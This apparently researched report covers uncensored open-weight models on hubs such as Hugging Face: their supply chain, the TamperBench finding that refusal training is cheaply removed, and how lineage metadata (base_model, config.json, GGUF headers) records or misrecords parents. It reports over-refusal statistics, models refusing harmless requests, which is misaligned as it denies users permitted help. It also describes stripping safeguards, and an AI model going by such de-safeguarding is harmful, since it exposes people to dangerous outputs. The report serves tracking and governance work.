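# Tracking uncensored models on public model hubs: distribution, lineage metadata and governance options

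## Open-weight models, hubs and uncensored copies

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, usually billions of them, and they determine nearly everything it can do. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can therefore use the model without the developer. Model hubs are websites that store such models for public download. They hold the developers' originals and a much larger number of altered versions. Thousands of these are uncensored models, which somebody has changed so that they no longer refuse the requests the developer trained the original to refuse. Most uncensored models are language models, the kind behind chatbots. Security researchers, hub moderators, policy staff and occasionally journalists now track them.

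### Weights, refusals and release

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, so they can log and filter exchanges with users or close accounts. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses these controls. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that other people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight. It also judged open-weight models to be less than a year behind the best closed ones. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the lag at only several months. The size of this gap matters because an uncensored copy inherits its abilities from the model it came from.

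Models learn to refuse requests late in training. The first and longest stage teaches a model to continue text, but does not give it a consistent tendency to refuse. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which teaches it, among other things, to decline certain requests, such as for help with a bomb. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the model's weights. It is not a separate filter, though a company that serves a closed model can also add one.

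Anyone with modest hardware can now cheaply remove the refusals from current open-weight models while keeping most of their abilities. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this, from a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group. For each of 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the team looked for the alteration that made the model most willing to give harmful answers while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models ended above 0.74, including five with extra defences that researchers had designed against tampering. Only one defence clearly lowered the harmfulness score, by 0.12, and it had already cut the model's exam score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

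The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, and several were base versions, released without the usual safety training, so they had few refusals to lose. Hossain and colleagues also tried a narrower set of alterations on two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion weights, and both lost their refusals about as completely as the small ones. The finding is solid for models that run on a good laptop and a reasonable extrapolation for the very largest. Makers of uncensored models mostly work with small models anyway, concentrating on the range from 3 to 8 billion weights, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs.

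### What a hub does

The largest hub is Hugging Face, which began in New York in 2016 as a computational linguistics start-up. It gives each model a repository, a folder that holds the weights, some configuration files and a README. The README is also the model card, which explains what the model is for. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, structured fields at the top of the README let visitors filter models by language, licence or the model they derive from. The uploader fills in these fields, sometimes with help from software.

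*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) counted over 300,000 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2023. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reported more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and more than 18 million users. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the chipmaker that has agreed to buy Hugging Face. A "model" in these totals means a repository, and several repositories can hold the same weights, so the number of distinct models is lower, but nobody has published by how much.

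Most of these repositories see little traffic. In a review of the previous year, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the models on its hub had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A large number of uncensored models is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that many people use them.

Four other sites come up often in this subject. ModelScope is a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, and many Chinese users use it the way people elsewhere use Hugging Face. The Ollama registry is a catalogue of models for Ollama, a program that downloads a model and runs it on the user's own machine with a single command. Civitai specialises in image-generation models. GitHub hosts code, including the applications that developers build to use models.

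### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is any model made from another. Hugging Face's software recognises four relations between a derivative and its parent, the model that somebody directly altered:

- A fine-tune is the parent after further training on new material. Its weights have changed, and it is a complete model that runs without the parent.
- An adapter is a small file of additional weights that works only when loaded together with the parent. It may be a hundredth of the parent's size or less.
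- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, and so has several parents.
- A quantized copy stores the parent's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is the difference between needing a costly graphics card and needing an ordinary laptop. Quality drops a little. Nobody has tried to teach the model anything.

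An uncensored model can take any of these forms, and a quantized copy of an uncensored model is also uncensored. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that quantized copies were common among language models but made up less than 0.15% of vision models. Hugging Face encourages the practice by suggesting that developers put quantized versions in a separate repository for users with limited hardware and link them back to the original.

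Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and the chain from a model back to its earliest ancestor is its lineage. That ancestor is the root, and models that share a root (or, in looser usage, an architecture) form a family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these families across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, a language model in IBM's Granite series had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Sixteen of these had no derivatives. The other two, both fine-tunes, had derivatives that branched repeatedly, bringing the tree to 146 derivatives over five generations. These counts include only derivatives whose uploaders had declared a parent.

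The reported size of a model family also depends on who counts it and how. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 when including every model tagged Qwen. In August Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were over 300,000. Some of the difference must be growth over five months, but some surely comes from differing definitions, since the two March figures are far apart despite describing the same hub at the same time.

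### The supply chain

10a Labs describes the trade in uncensored models as a supply chain, which is a reasonably good description. A developer such as Meta or Alibaba releases a model. A producer, an account that makes uncensored models, downloads it, alters it and uploads the result to a new repository. A redistributor, an account that repackages other people's models, turns that into quantized copies, often at several levels of compression and in several file formats to suit the programs people use to run models at home. Somebody may add one of the copies to the Ollama registry. An application builder then writes a chatbot or a security tool around it and publishes the code on GitHub, and the person who installs the tool may never see the name of the original model.

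Producers and redistributors are mostly different accounts, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate. Some redistributors take requests from the public. At least one converts models of every sort in bulk, and uncensored models make up a small part of its output. A commercial AI service also commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer, and the same hobbyist redistributors then repackaged it as they would any other. According to Hugging Face's review, individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models are intermediaries who now steer much of what typical users can run. This applies to open models in general, nearly all of them innocuous, so uncensored copies spread through the same conversion and redistribution that makes ordinary models usable on cheap computers.

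Unlike physical goods, model weights can stay available after their producer stops supplying them, because they are files and every account along the distribution chain holds a complete copy. Deleting the producer's repository does not remove copies that others have already made. However, much of the traffic passes through very few websites, which is why *Moderating Model Marketplaces* called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy.

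### Why people want uncensored models, and why others fear them

Some of the arguments in this debate are for open weights in general. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says users are drawn to open-weight models because they can inspect and change them, keep their data private, control deployment and often pay less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open models decentralise power and make safety research possible. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on site doesn't need an uncensored model, but it does need the right to alter the weights, and no developer has found a dependable way to grant that right while preventing users from removing refusals.

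People also use uncensored models to avoid refusals. A security tester hired to attack a client's network wants a model that will help write the attack. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, the head of an AI security company named such research as a legitimate use, and a counterterrorism researcher suggested that police might use altered models to simulate possible attacks. Writers of violent or sexual fiction often run into refusals, and 10a Labs found storytelling and role-play programs among the applications built on uncensored models. Safety researchers also need these models. The Waterloo and FAR.AI team had to make some in order to measure how safeguards fail.

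Models can also over-refuse, turning down harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models (a different 21 from Waterloo's) and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts on one benchmark. One Llama model refused to help plan a website for debate about free speech and rejected a message from a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish.

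The complaint is fair, but the same audit shows that a model can avoid most needless refusals without complying with harmful requests. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones, and one Qwen model did well on both counts, with 0.80% wrongful refusals and 0.16% harmful compliance. A user tired of needless refusals could therefore pick a better-calibrated model. Better calibration does not answer people who object to who decides what a model refuses. The developer of one popular uncensoring tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

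People who fear uncensored models start from the same property, that nobody controls which answers the user can get. The Waterloo team worries about mass disinformation, elaborate email scams and step-by-step instructions for hazardous chemicals. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The capability he describes actually trails the frontier by some months, but that is little comfort if frontier models were already dangerous by then, as they may have been for hacking.

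NPR's story also reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended an uncensoring tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. The counterterrorism researcher was most disturbed by how cheerfully the altered models he had tried praised the idea of building a bomb, and he wondered what such encouragement would do to someone isolated. These are anecdotes, and the chat room claim is a boast. Because the models run on private machines where no company keeps a log, better evidence is hard to come by, and nobody can show that the harm is small.

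### What a tracker needs to find out

Even without settling that dispute, someone who finds an uncensored model on a hub under an unfamiliar name may need to know what it came from, how many copies exist and who could act. These facts may be hard to establish. The uploader may have named the parent model, named the wrong one or left the field blank. Copies may exist in other accounts, in other registries and on disks that no search can reach. The developer wrote the licence but does not control the repository, which is run by a hub that has no control over copies elsewhere, and the producer may be known only by a pseudonym. The easiest place to start is the repository and the information its uploader provided there.

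## Reading a repository's record of where a model came from

A repository can record a model's parent in the README's front matter, the files stored with the weights, the README's body text and the repository's name. Uploaders write some of these entries and software writes others, often for purposes unrelated to lineage. The entries can disagree, so it helps to know how each one got there.

In this invented example, a developer releases Heron-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. A producer removes its refusals and uploads the result as Heron-8B-Uncensored, and a redistributor makes a quantized copy of that model. A hobbyist merges Heron-8B-Uncensored with Heron-8B-Story, a novelist's fine-tune of Heron-8B, and calls the result Midnight-8B. Each model's identifier on a hub is an account name, a slash and a repository name. The account names here state the account's role, as in `producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored`.

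Three kinds of file matter besides the README. Software uses the configuration file, `config.json`, to build the network before loading the weights. An adapter has its own version, `adapter_config.json`. The third kind is a GGUF file, which packs a whole model into one file for programs that run models on home computers. It starts with a header of descriptive entries.

| Entry | Who or what writes it | Required? | Does the hub check it? | What it identifies |
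|---|---|---|---|---|
| `base_model` in the front matter | Uploader or training tool | No | Form of the identifier | Parent, or several for a merge |
| `base_model_relation` in the front matter | Uploader; the hub infers it if blank | No | Not for truth | How the model derives from its parent |
| `license`, `datasets`, `tags` in the front matter | Uploader or training tool | No | Not for truth | At most a hint of the root |
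| `_name_or_path` in `config.json` | Software that saves the model | No | No documented check | The model or folder that the software loaded, often the parent |
| `model_type`, `architectures` in `config.json` | Software that saves the model | `model_type`, for automatic loading | No documented check of lineage | Architecture only |
| `base_model_name_or_path` in `adapter_config.json` | Software that saves the adapter | Yes, for automatic loading | Warns if it is not text | Parent |
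| `general.architecture` in a GGUF header | Conversion program | Yes | No documented check | Architecture only |
| `general.base_model` entries in a GGUF header | Conversion program | No | No documented check | Often the grandparent |
| Text of the model card | Uploader or tool | No | No | Anything |
| Repository name | Uploader | Yes | Not for lineage | Anything |

### The front matter

Front matter sits at the top of the README between two lines of three hyphens. Its format, YAML, is little more than a list of names and values. The five repositories in the example might contain these lines:

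```yaml
# developer/Heron-8B
license: apache-2.0

# producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored
license: apache-2.0
base_model: developer/Heron-8B
tags:
  - uncensored

# redistributor/Heron-8B-Uncensored-GGUF
base_model: producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored
base_model_relation: quantized

# novelist/Heron-8B-Story
base_model: developer/Heron-8B
base_model_relation: finetune

# merger/Midnight-8B
base_model:
  - producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored
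  - novelist/Heron-8B-Story
```

The most important field is `base_model`, which is for a model's direct parent, although people usually use "base model" to mean the original model at the start of a chain. For example, the sample value in Hugging Face's documentation is Zephyr 7B beta, itself a fine-tune of Mistral 7B. The sample for a quantized copy in Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* is `username/original-model`, which is less clear because someone quantizing Heron-8B-Uncensored could reasonably take it to mean Heron-8B.

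Uploaders can fill in the front matter through a web form, by editing the README or with a Python library. Hugging Face notes that many tools also add it automatically during upload. A completed `base_model` field therefore does not prove that a person considered which model the upload was based on, and a mistake in a popular tool can produce the same wrong entry in many repositories.

The other fields give indirect evidence. A licence named after a model family, such as `llama3`, hints at the root, but the uploader can choose a licence that differs from the parent's. The `datasets` field lists training data, which may indicate what someone tried to teach the model, but not which model they started from. Uploaders can invent any tag. The `uncensored` tag in the example helps people find such models but doesn't identify the parent.

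Hugging Face's API, which researchers use to collect records in bulk, returns the parent as another tag. The tag for the producer's model would be `base_model:finetune:developer/Heron-8B`. Laufer and colleagues used such tags to connect the models in their family trees. Because the hub computes most tags from the front matter, a matching tag does not independently confirm what the uploader wrote.

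The interface also returns the repository's creation date, which the uploader doesn't supply. If a parent model's repository is newer than its child's, the claimed relationship is worth checking, although the developer may simply have uploaded the parent again. This check doesn't work for old models. Laufer and colleagues found that every repository created before 2 March 2022 has that day listed as its creation date.

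### Configuration files

The configuration files of three of these models might include the following, along with many entries for the size and shape of the network:

```text
developer/Heron-8B
  "model_type": "llama"
  "architectures": ["LlamaForCausalLM"]

producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored
  "_name_or_path": "developer/Heron-8B"
  "model_type": "llama"
  "architectures": ["LlamaForCausalLM"]

merger/Midnight-8B
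  "_name_or_path": "producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored"
  "model_type": "llama"
  "architectures": ["LlamaForCausalLM"]
```

All three have the same `model_type`, which specifies the kind of network that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models, should build. The `architectures` entry names the matching code. Neither entry shows that a model descends from Meta's Llama, because other developers, including Heron's, have used the Llama design but trained their own weights from scratch, and their configuration files have the same `model_type`.

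The `_name_or_path` entry can be much more informative. According to Hugging Face's documentation for Transformers, it stores whatever text a program supplied when loading the model. If the producer loaded `developer/Heron-8B` from the hub, altered it and saved it, that identifier can end up in the new configuration file automatically. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration of a real small chatbot from a repository named "rockchatbot". Its `_name_or_path` is `microsoft/DialoGPT-small` and its `model_type` is `gpt2`. The first entry identifies a specific source model, while the second identifies only a design and the repository's name identifies neither.

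An automatic entry is useful evidence of parentage because nobody wrote it to impress or mislead, though anyone can edit the file afterwards. It has three weaknesses. Many people download a model before working on it, and the entry then records the path to a folder on their disk. An uploader may copy the parent's configuration file unchanged, in which case the entry describes how the parent was made. The entry also holds only one value, which is why Midnight-8B's file omits the story model.

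If the producer had released an adapter instead of a complete model, `adapter_config.json` would hold `developer/Heron-8B` under `base_model_name_or_path`. This is usually the best lineage entry in a repository, because software needs it to load the adapter. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, Transformers reads the entry, fetches the model it names and loads the adapter on top.

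### GGUF headers

The GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires the header to give the model's architecture and, if the model is quantized, the version of the quantization format. Optional entries can record each parent model's name, organisation and repository. Other optional entries, beginning `general.source`, can point to the model the file was converted from.

What ends up there depends on the conversion program. llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models, includes a converter that reads the README and `config.json` of the model it is converting. Going by a 2025 version of the code, the redistributor's file would get a header with these entries, unless the redistributor overrode them:

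```text
general.architecture               llama
general.name                       Heron 8B
general.organization               Developer
general.finetune                   Uncensored
general.base_model.0.name          Heron 8B
general.base_model.0.organization  Developer
```

The header is quite misleading because it gives the quantized copy's grandparent as its base model. The converter copies the parent that the producer declared, which is correct only for the producer's own model. The name and organisation also belong to the original, because the converter takes them from `_name_or_path` when the README supplies no others. Only the word "Uncensored" points to the alteration, and the converter takes it from the name of the folder on the redistributor's computer, so it would be missing if the folder were called `temp`.

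The `general.source` entries could have prevented the confusion, but the converter fills them only from README fields that aren't part of Hugging Face's standard. A header's base-model entry is therefore best read as the declared parent of the model that somebody converted. The entry will be missing if the redistributor didn't download the README along with the weights.

### The card's text and the repository's name

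A model card's ordinary text may contain the fullest account of a model's origins, since an uploader can explain details there that don't fit in the fields. Tools also write some of this text. The card in a repository named *test-gguf*, for example, comes from mergekit, a program for merging models, and gives the merging method and full recipe. The recipe includes a line beginning `base_model:`, like the field in the front matter, but in mergekit this line names the model used as the reference during the merge, usually one of several ingredients. A script that searches the whole README for `base_model:` could find this line and record only one of the merge's two parents.

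A repository's name is the only clue to a model's origin that every repository has. The name Heron-8B-Uncensored-GGUF suggests the root model, size, alteration and file format. It doesn't identify the producer, and a popular model may have several uncensored versions by different accounts. The name Midnight-8B gives only the size. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024), a study of 52,227 language models, counted 148 naming practices and found that only 17% of the altered models had a keyword for the kind of alteration in their names. GGUF files have their own naming convention, with places for the base name, size, fine-tune, version and number format, but not for the parent's account. According to the GGUF specification, existing names are too varied for software to read reliably.

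### How the hub builds the model tree

Hugging Face links models through `base_model` and shows the result on each model's page as a "model tree". Visitors can go from a model to its declared parent, or list the derivatives whose uploaders declared it as theirs. For the Heron family, the complete set of links looks like this:

```text
developer/Heron-8B
├── finetune: producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored
│   ├── quantized: redistributor/Heron-8B-Uncensored-GGUF
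│   └── merge: merger/Midnight-8B
└── finetune: novelist/Heron-8B-Story
    └── merge: merger/Midnight-8B (the same repository)
```

Midnight-8B appears twice because it has two parents, so strictly speaking the family is a graph, not a tree. Adding up the derivatives on each branch therefore gives five, although there are only four repositories below Heron-8B. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they compared relatives so that they could work with true trees. Someone tracking uncensored models needs to include merges, since a merge can carry an uncensored model's weights into a repository with an unrelated name.

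The producer and the merger left `base_model_relation` blank, so the hub has to infer both relations. Hugging Face's documentation confirms that the hub does this but doesn't explain how. The hub probably uses clues such as two parents for a merge, an adapter configuration for an adapter, and a GGUF file for a quantized copy, and falls back on "finetune" when it finds none.

A discussion on the site, *Base_model showing up as finetune*, fits that guess. A redistributor asked why the hub had labelled a quantized copy as a fine-tune. Another user thought the software had found no weights to examine because the main branch had none. The redistributor kept each level of compression in its own branch, a parallel version of the repository. A reply also quoted the documentation on how an uploader can set the relation by hand, for instance with `base_model_relation: quantized`.

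Setting the relation by hand can also introduce errors. Snider and Virgil, correcting the card of a model derived from Google's Gemma, explained that they had declared a fine-tune as a quantized copy, and the hub had accepted it. Such a mistake keeps the link to the parent but puts the model in the wrong group, so a search for fine-tunes would have missed this one. OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes a similar display on another hub, with the same four groups.

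### What a bad entry does to the tree

Suppose first that the producer leaves `base_model` blank. Heron-8B loses its uncensored child and also the quantized copy, even though the redistributor filled in every field correctly, because the copy's only connection to the original ran through the producer's repository:

```text
developer/Heron-8B
└── finetune: novelist/Heron-8B-Story
    └── merge: merger/Midnight-8B

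producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored
├── quantized: redistributor/Heron-8B-Uncensored-GGUF
└── merge: merger/Midnight-8B
```

The uncensored model now looks like the root of its own small family. Midnight-8B still belongs to Heron's family through the story model, but the record no longer shows that its other parent also came from Heron. This also makes searches less reliable. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) announced an option that hides every derivative and leaves the original models. Such a filter can't identify a derivative with no declared parent, so Heron-8B-Uncensored would presumably stay on the list of originals.

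Now suppose the producer fills in the field, but the redistributor names the root instead of the parent:

```text
developer/Heron-8B
├── quantized: redistributor/Heron-8B-Uncensored-GGUF
├── finetune: producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored
│   └── merge: merger/Midnight-8B
└── finetune: novelist/Heron-8B-Story
    └── merge: merger/Midnight-8B
```

The family still has the right number of members, so someone measuring Heron's popularity would notice nothing wrong. For someone tracking the uncensored model, this is worse than a blank because the record looks complete. The quantized copy is listed among the ordinary quantized copies of a model that refuses, and the producer's page shows no quantized copies at all. If the redistributor had also dropped "Uncensored" from the name, little in the front matter would show that the copy was uncensored. Checking the GGUF header could make matters worse, since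 llama.cpp would have put Heron-8B there anyway, and the two entries would agree while both omitted the true parent.

The last kind of error can arise when a developer loads the parent model from a local folder. In October 2024, valayDave (2024) reported in *Trainer.push_to_hub() with PEFT doesn't work* that Hugging Face had refused an upload. The developer had trained an adapter on a locally loaded model, and the software had automatically written the folder's path into `base_model`. The hub's check rejected the path and asked for a model identifier. This check concerns the form of the entry, so a well-formed identifier for the wrong model could still pass.

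If Heron's producer got the same error, the correct fix would be to replace the path with `developer/Heron-8B`. Deleting the line would be quicker but would produce the broken tree of the first case. The path might remain in `config.json`, where something like `/home/user/models/heron-8b` would still let a human reader guess the parent, but it is harder to identify the parent with software. llama.cpp's converter ignores any `_name_or_path` with more than one slash, treating it as a location on a disk. A short relative path such as `models/heron-8b` has only one slash, so the converter doesn't ignore it, and it looks exactly like the identifier of a model by an account called "models".

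### Why package managers keep better records

Programmers solved a similar problem long ago. Packages on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python, declare which other packages they need, and the installer reads that list and downloads them. The lists stay reasonably accurate because people depend on them. If an author forgets an entry, the program will probably crash when someone tries it on a clean machine, and that person will complain.

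A missing parent causes no such crash. To load Heron-8B-Uncensored, Transformers reads `config.json`, builds an empty network of the right shape and fills it with weights from the repository. The repository contains all 8 billion weights, so Transformers never needs Heron-8B. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues compare `config.json` to npm's `package.json`. The comparison is fair for running a model, but `config.json` has no list of parents that the software must fetch. Applications don't supply such a list either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, traced the models behind 12,180 code repositories on GitHub. They could read each model's identifier from the code that loaded it, but had to use Hugging Face's metadata to find its parents.

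Adapters are the exception, because an adapter is useless without its parent. In *HTTPError*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user tried to load an adapter whose base-model entry was empty, and the software failed after looking for a model called "None". But the entry can also be a local path, which works only on a machine where the folder exists. An answer in another thread, *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows*, suggests overwriting the entry with a local path. That is sensible for someone working offline, but if the adapter is later uploaded to a hub, the path does not identify the base model.

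The comparison also makes package managers look somewhat better at recording origins than they are. A fine-tune is more like a fork, an edited copy of a program, than a program that uses a library. npm doesn't require the author of a fork to declare the original, and the fork installs without it. Package registries are good at recording what a package needs to run, but someone tracking uncensored models needs to know what a model was made from. Adopting npm's rule on a model hub would improve the record for adapters but do almost nothing for fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies.

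## Judging how complete and accurate the lineage record is

About 30% of the models on Hugging Face declare a parent. Many of the other 70% have no parent to declare, so a missing entry doesn't always mean bad documentation. Some of the declared parents are also wrong. Researchers have audited the record several times since 2022, but they used different samples and counted different things, so their percentages are hard to compare directly.

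### What researchers have counted

The most ambitious attempt to count useful lineage information, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), is now two years old. It covered more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face, of which at least 36%, roughly 290,000, had no model card. The researchers used Llama 3, a language model, to read the other 510,000 cards and found that about 35% contained nothing useful about the model's origins. That left about 330,000 models, or 40% of the total, with some lineage information, but many of their cards named only the root model. After reading 500 cards themselves, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the parent. That is fewer than about 165,000 models, or a fifth of the total.

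The last figure would be the most useful to someone tracking models, but it is also the least reliable. Llama 3 may have misread some cards. The researchers had no independent list of true parents, so they could judge only what a card appeared to show. Their total also includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name.

Later audits mostly count structured fields, which software can do exactly. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models on 8 August 2025. Of these, 568,496 (29.6%) had a `base_model` entry, and only 7.1% named any training data. Horwitz and colleagues also counted what uploaders had written in the ordinary text of the card, so the drop from 40% to 29.6% doesn't mean documentation got worse.

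Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models in 2025, close to the 64% implied by the 2024 analysis. When a parent and child model both had cards, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter, roughly half the length of the parent's. Shorter cards matter less for lineage than for other purposes, because one line naming the right parent is enough. They also found that missing cards are far more common among models with no declared relatives, while models with declared relatives almost always have a card. That is nearly inevitable for child models, because the `base_model` field is part of the card.

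In their work on filling in missing metadata, Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of language models' entries for licence and for reuse method (fine-tuning, merging and so on) were blank. Their sample probably makes the hub's metadata look more complete than it is. They excluded models with no task label, which averaged 168 downloads compared with 2,168 for the rest, and then excluded those with no accessible configuration file. Their starting snapshot, from January 2025, has 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header of an Excel sheet, so it may be missing some models.

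The most recent audit, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), examines AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of the models, data and licences used to build an AI system. It used a tool that builds an AIBOM from the information it finds in a repository and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54, and no model scored below 46.6. These scores overstate how much information the repositories contain, because a fifth of the points are for entries the tool writes itself, such as the file format and serial number. Models averaged only 19.5% on the part of the score that covers the model card. Nearly every AIBOM had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

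The tool probably caused some of those gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although Hugging Face's model card template has a space for one. The study is even less useful for judging lineage, because its table of results has no row for the parent model. Many of the 269 models with the top score were quantized copies, and a copy that named the wrong parent could have received the same score.

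Popularity affects all these figures. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reported that only 43% of models had a card in October 2022, but those models drew 90.5% of downloads. The pattern is similar for licences. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, found a machine-readable licence for 37.8% of all models in July 2024, while Erfan and colleagues found one for 73% of models with more than 100 downloads. Some of that difference may come from the two years between the studies, but popular models clearly have better records. Figures should therefore be weighted by downloads when measuring how well documented the models in use are, but left unweighted when tracing every copy, since a model with few downloads can still be the parent of another.

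| Snapshot | Source | Models counted | Entry | Share with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | *What's documented in AI?* | 74,970, all types | Model card | 43% |
| 2024 | Horwitz and colleagues | Over 800,000, all types | Card with some lineage information | About 40% |
| July 2024 | Stalnaker | 760,460, all types | Licence | 37.8% |
| January 2025 | Ajibode and colleagues | 317,133 language models with a task label and configuration file | Licence; reuse method | Under half for each |
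| 2025 | Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million, all types | Model card | 67% |
| August 2025 | Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385, all types | `base_model` | 29.6% |
| 2026 | Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, mostly language models | Licence; training data | 73%; 39% |

### Why 29.6% is not the share of derivatives that declare a parent

A model trained from scratch has no parent, so a blank `base_model` field is correct. Hugging Face hosts many such models. Stalnaker found more than 5,600 repositories named "ppo-LunarLander-v2", after a standard exercise in training a small model, usually from scratch, to land a simulated spacecraft.

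The share of derivatives that declare a parent has a different denominator:

```text
share = declared derivatives / all derivatives
      = 568,496 / (568,496 + U)
```

Here U is the number of derivatives among the 1,353,889 models with a blank field. The share would be 29.6% if all of those models were derivatives and 100% if none were. The published figure is therefore the minimum, assuming that the models with an entry are derivatives.

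Narrowing the range would require drawing a random sample of the models with blank fields and checking how many have a parent. None of the audits above includes such a sample. The checking would take either provenance tests, which compare the models' weights or outputs, or a lot of reading. If 600 models in a sample of 1,000 had a parent, U would be about 812,000 and the share would be 41%. If only 200 did, the share would be 68%.

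Anyone tracking uncensored models would also want to refine this estimate. The total includes image, speech and game-playing models, and the share for language models alone could be quite different. A merge that names only one of its two parents counts as declared, although half of its ancestry is missing. The formula also measures only whether derivatives have an entry. Measuring accuracy would require drawing a second sample, from models whose field is filled in, and checking whether each named parent is the true one. Until someone does this, there is no good evidence for a claim that the hub's record is "30% complete" or "mostly accurate".

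### Missing, wrong, too coarse or out of date

The record for a derivative can fail in four ways, and software can detect some of them much more easily than others.

10a Labs could not identify the origin of 777 repositories in its census of uncensored models. Most were repackaged copies of models with invented names, and their uploaders had left out the base-model metadata. A typical case would be a quantized copy of Midnight-8B with a blank `base_model` field. The licence is not a reliable guide to the missing parent, since Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of child models had a different licence from their parents.

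Counting blank fields is slightly harder than it looks. Stalnaker found three ways of recording that a model had no declared licence: an empty list, an empty text string and the value "None". Another 7,258 model cards were unavailable through Hugging Face's API, nearly always because the owner required visitors to accept terms first. A script that doesn't check for this would record those models as undocumented, even though a person with an account could read their cards.

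Some lineage entries are wrong or ambiguous. In Stalnaker's data, 675 models declared themselves as their own parent, and 1,416 entries in the training-data field named a model. Some of those entries may be mistakes, while others may mean that the uploader trained on text the named model had produced. There were also 16,477 references that gave a parent's name without its account. An uploader who writes "roberta-base" probably means the well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other repositories had the same name.

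Software can find these errors because the entries are impossible or ambiguous. Plausible errors are harder to detect, such as when a redistributor names Heron-8B as the parent of a copy of Heron-8B-Uncensored. The count of 675 self-declared parents therefore includes only impossible entries, and the number of plausible errors is unknown.

In their 2024 study of names and versions, Ajibode and colleagues reported that 98% of the language models they examined had a configuration file that identified the base model. This is higher than the 29.6% because "base model" there means something like Llama, BERT or Mistral. All 52,227 models in the study went back to 299 of these, and the top 15 accounted for 86%. This is good enough for measuring which developers' designs are popular, but too coarse to help much with finding a model's parent, since Llama alone accounted for about a fifth of the models.

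Many of the informative cards in the 2024 analysis had a milder version of this fault. They named the root model correctly but omitted every step between it and the model being described. For a quantized copy of an uncensored model, the omitted steps include the removal of refusals.

A lineage entry can be correct when the uploader writes it and go out of date when the parent model's identifier changes. Stalnaker found 596 models whose identifiers had changed because the account or the model had been renamed. One medical model went from "openbiollm-llama3-70b" to "Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B". Hugging Face gives every model a permanent internal number, but uploaders refer to parents by name, and the hub does not update those references after a change.

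For now, Hugging Face redirects visitors from the old name to the new one. Stalnaker could not tell how long the redirection lasts or what would happen if someone else took the old name. If someone did, the old entry might lead to an unrelated model and still look valid.

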